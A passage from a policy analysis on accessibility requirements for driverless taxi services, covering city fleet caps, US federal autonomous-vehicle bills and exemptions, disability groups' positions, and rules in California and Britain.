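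A city can also let operators expand only if they serve disabled passengers well. The Institute for Progress suggested that the council publish measurable benchmarks that would qualify an operator for a larger fleet, including the quality of service for people with mobility problems. It also thinks operators should be required to provide WAVs as their fleets expand. Under such a rule, a company could start with 200 cars and human-driven vans, and add 400 more cars only after wheelchair users' waits had matched everyone else's for, say, six months. Blind riders would have service from the start, and the company would have a commercial reason to improve the vans.

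The first version of Allen's bill would have let the transportation department raise the 200-car limit after approving an operator's plan. Under the revised bill, only a new law could raise the limit, so an operator would not have gained extra cars by providing excellent accessible service.

### Federal proposals

Congress is debating the same question at the national level. In June, Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) reported that lawmakers had begun work on a surface transportation bill with provisions on autonomous vehicles. Disability groups had written to the committees before that work began.

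They agree most on driver's licenses. If a state's law treated the person who starts a driverless trip as the car's operator, that person might need a license to ride, and blind people cannot get one. In its *Letter to Senate Commerce, Science, and Technology Committee leaders* (2026), the National Federation of the Blind asked for a ban on requiring a license to hail or use a driverless car and cited the AV Accessibility Act, H.R. 4419. The coalition also supports a ban on discriminatory licensing. Such a ban would cost operators nothing and bring them customers, but it would not help people who cannot physically get into the car.

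The American Council of the Blind (2026) wrote to the same committee in support of a national framework for autonomous vehicles. A framework could help blind people in states that have not allowed the service, but it could take away local power to require ramps. The coalition analyzed two 2023 proposals. Representative Bob Latta's would stop states and cities from regulating the "design, construction, or performance" of autonomous vehicles. Representative Debbie Dingell's would do the same for 10 years or until a national framework was in place, whichever came first. The coalition wants any such law to leave room for stricter local access rules.

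A city writing rules now can reduce the risk that federal vehicle law overrides them by regulating service instead of vehicle design. If the city required a fifth of the cars to have ramps, a company could argue that this was a design rule and that federal law overrides it. The company would have more trouble making that argument against a requirement that wheelchair users wait no longer than other customers. A waiting-time rule would also spare the city from deciding what an accessible robotaxi looks like.

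Exemptions from federal safety standards, such as the one Zoox won in July, raise a similar problem. The limit is now 2,500 cars a year for each manufacturer. Latta's proposal would raise it to 100,000 and Dingell's to 80,000. Both would let a vehicle qualify for an exemption by giving disabled people access, "including non-visual access" for blind people. Under that wording, a company could win an exemption for 100,000 cars that serve blind riders well but have no room for a wheelchair. The Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund (DREDF) reported in August 2025 that members of the coalition's task force wanted these exemptions only for fleets that include WAVs. The coalition later went further in a letter, asking that each exempted vehicle be accessible to people with all disabilities and have automatic wheelchair securement.

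The stricter version could backfire if Congress adopted it now, because nobody sells automatic wheelchair securement for a robotaxi. No vehicle would qualify for the access exemption, and companies would apply on other grounds, as Zoox did. DREDF's version is easier to meet and would put some accessible vehicles into service.

Designers also have no official standard to follow. The coalition asked Congress to order the U.S. Access Board to write one for autonomous passenger vehicles and to set a deadline for the Justice and Transportation Departments to adopt it. The deadline matters most because if a robotaxi standard waited as long as the Board's 2016 ramp rules, which were still not binding this August, companies would build several generations of cars before it applied.

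The coalition also wants passengers to be able to take civil rights claims to court instead of private arbitration. Washington's bill would have barred operators from requiring passengers to agree to arbitration over liability in order to ride, though a company might have argued that this did not cover discrimination claims.

### California and Britain

When the California Public Utilities Commission first allowed companies to charge for driverless rides in 2020, one of its goals was to extend the benefits to all communities, including disabled people. It asked for plans and data but set no minimum number of accessible vehicles and no maximum wait. Six years later, Waymo offers human-driven vans in two metropolitan areas and the state has detailed trip records, but there is no standard for judging them. The commission's current rulemaking could set one, though the first proposed decision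 leaves out wheelchair access. Waymo has provided a real substitute service without numerical requirements, but it is unclear whether that service would survive if the company decided to save money.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows driverless passenger services before they can carry everyone, but it sets some accessibility requirements. Before granting a permit, ministers must consider whether the service is likely to improve understanding of how to design such services for older and disabled people. Each permit must also require the company to publish reports on what it does to meet those passengers' needs. The Act does not require a ramp or a substitute van, so a company could comply by reporting that wheelchair users cannot ride.

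Local authorities in Britain, unlike those in Georgia, can still refuse a driverless service that resembles a taxi, because it needs the consent of the local taxi licensing body. In London that body is Transport for London, which requires every black cab to be able to carry a passenger in a wheelchair. The government brought small commercial trials forward to spring 2026, ahead of the full system planned for late 2027, and Waymo and a partnership between Uber and the British company Wayve both announced plans for London. In Atlanta, a robotaxi without a ramp joined a market where most cars had none, but on a London taxi rank it would be the only vehicle that could not carry a passenger in a wheelchair.
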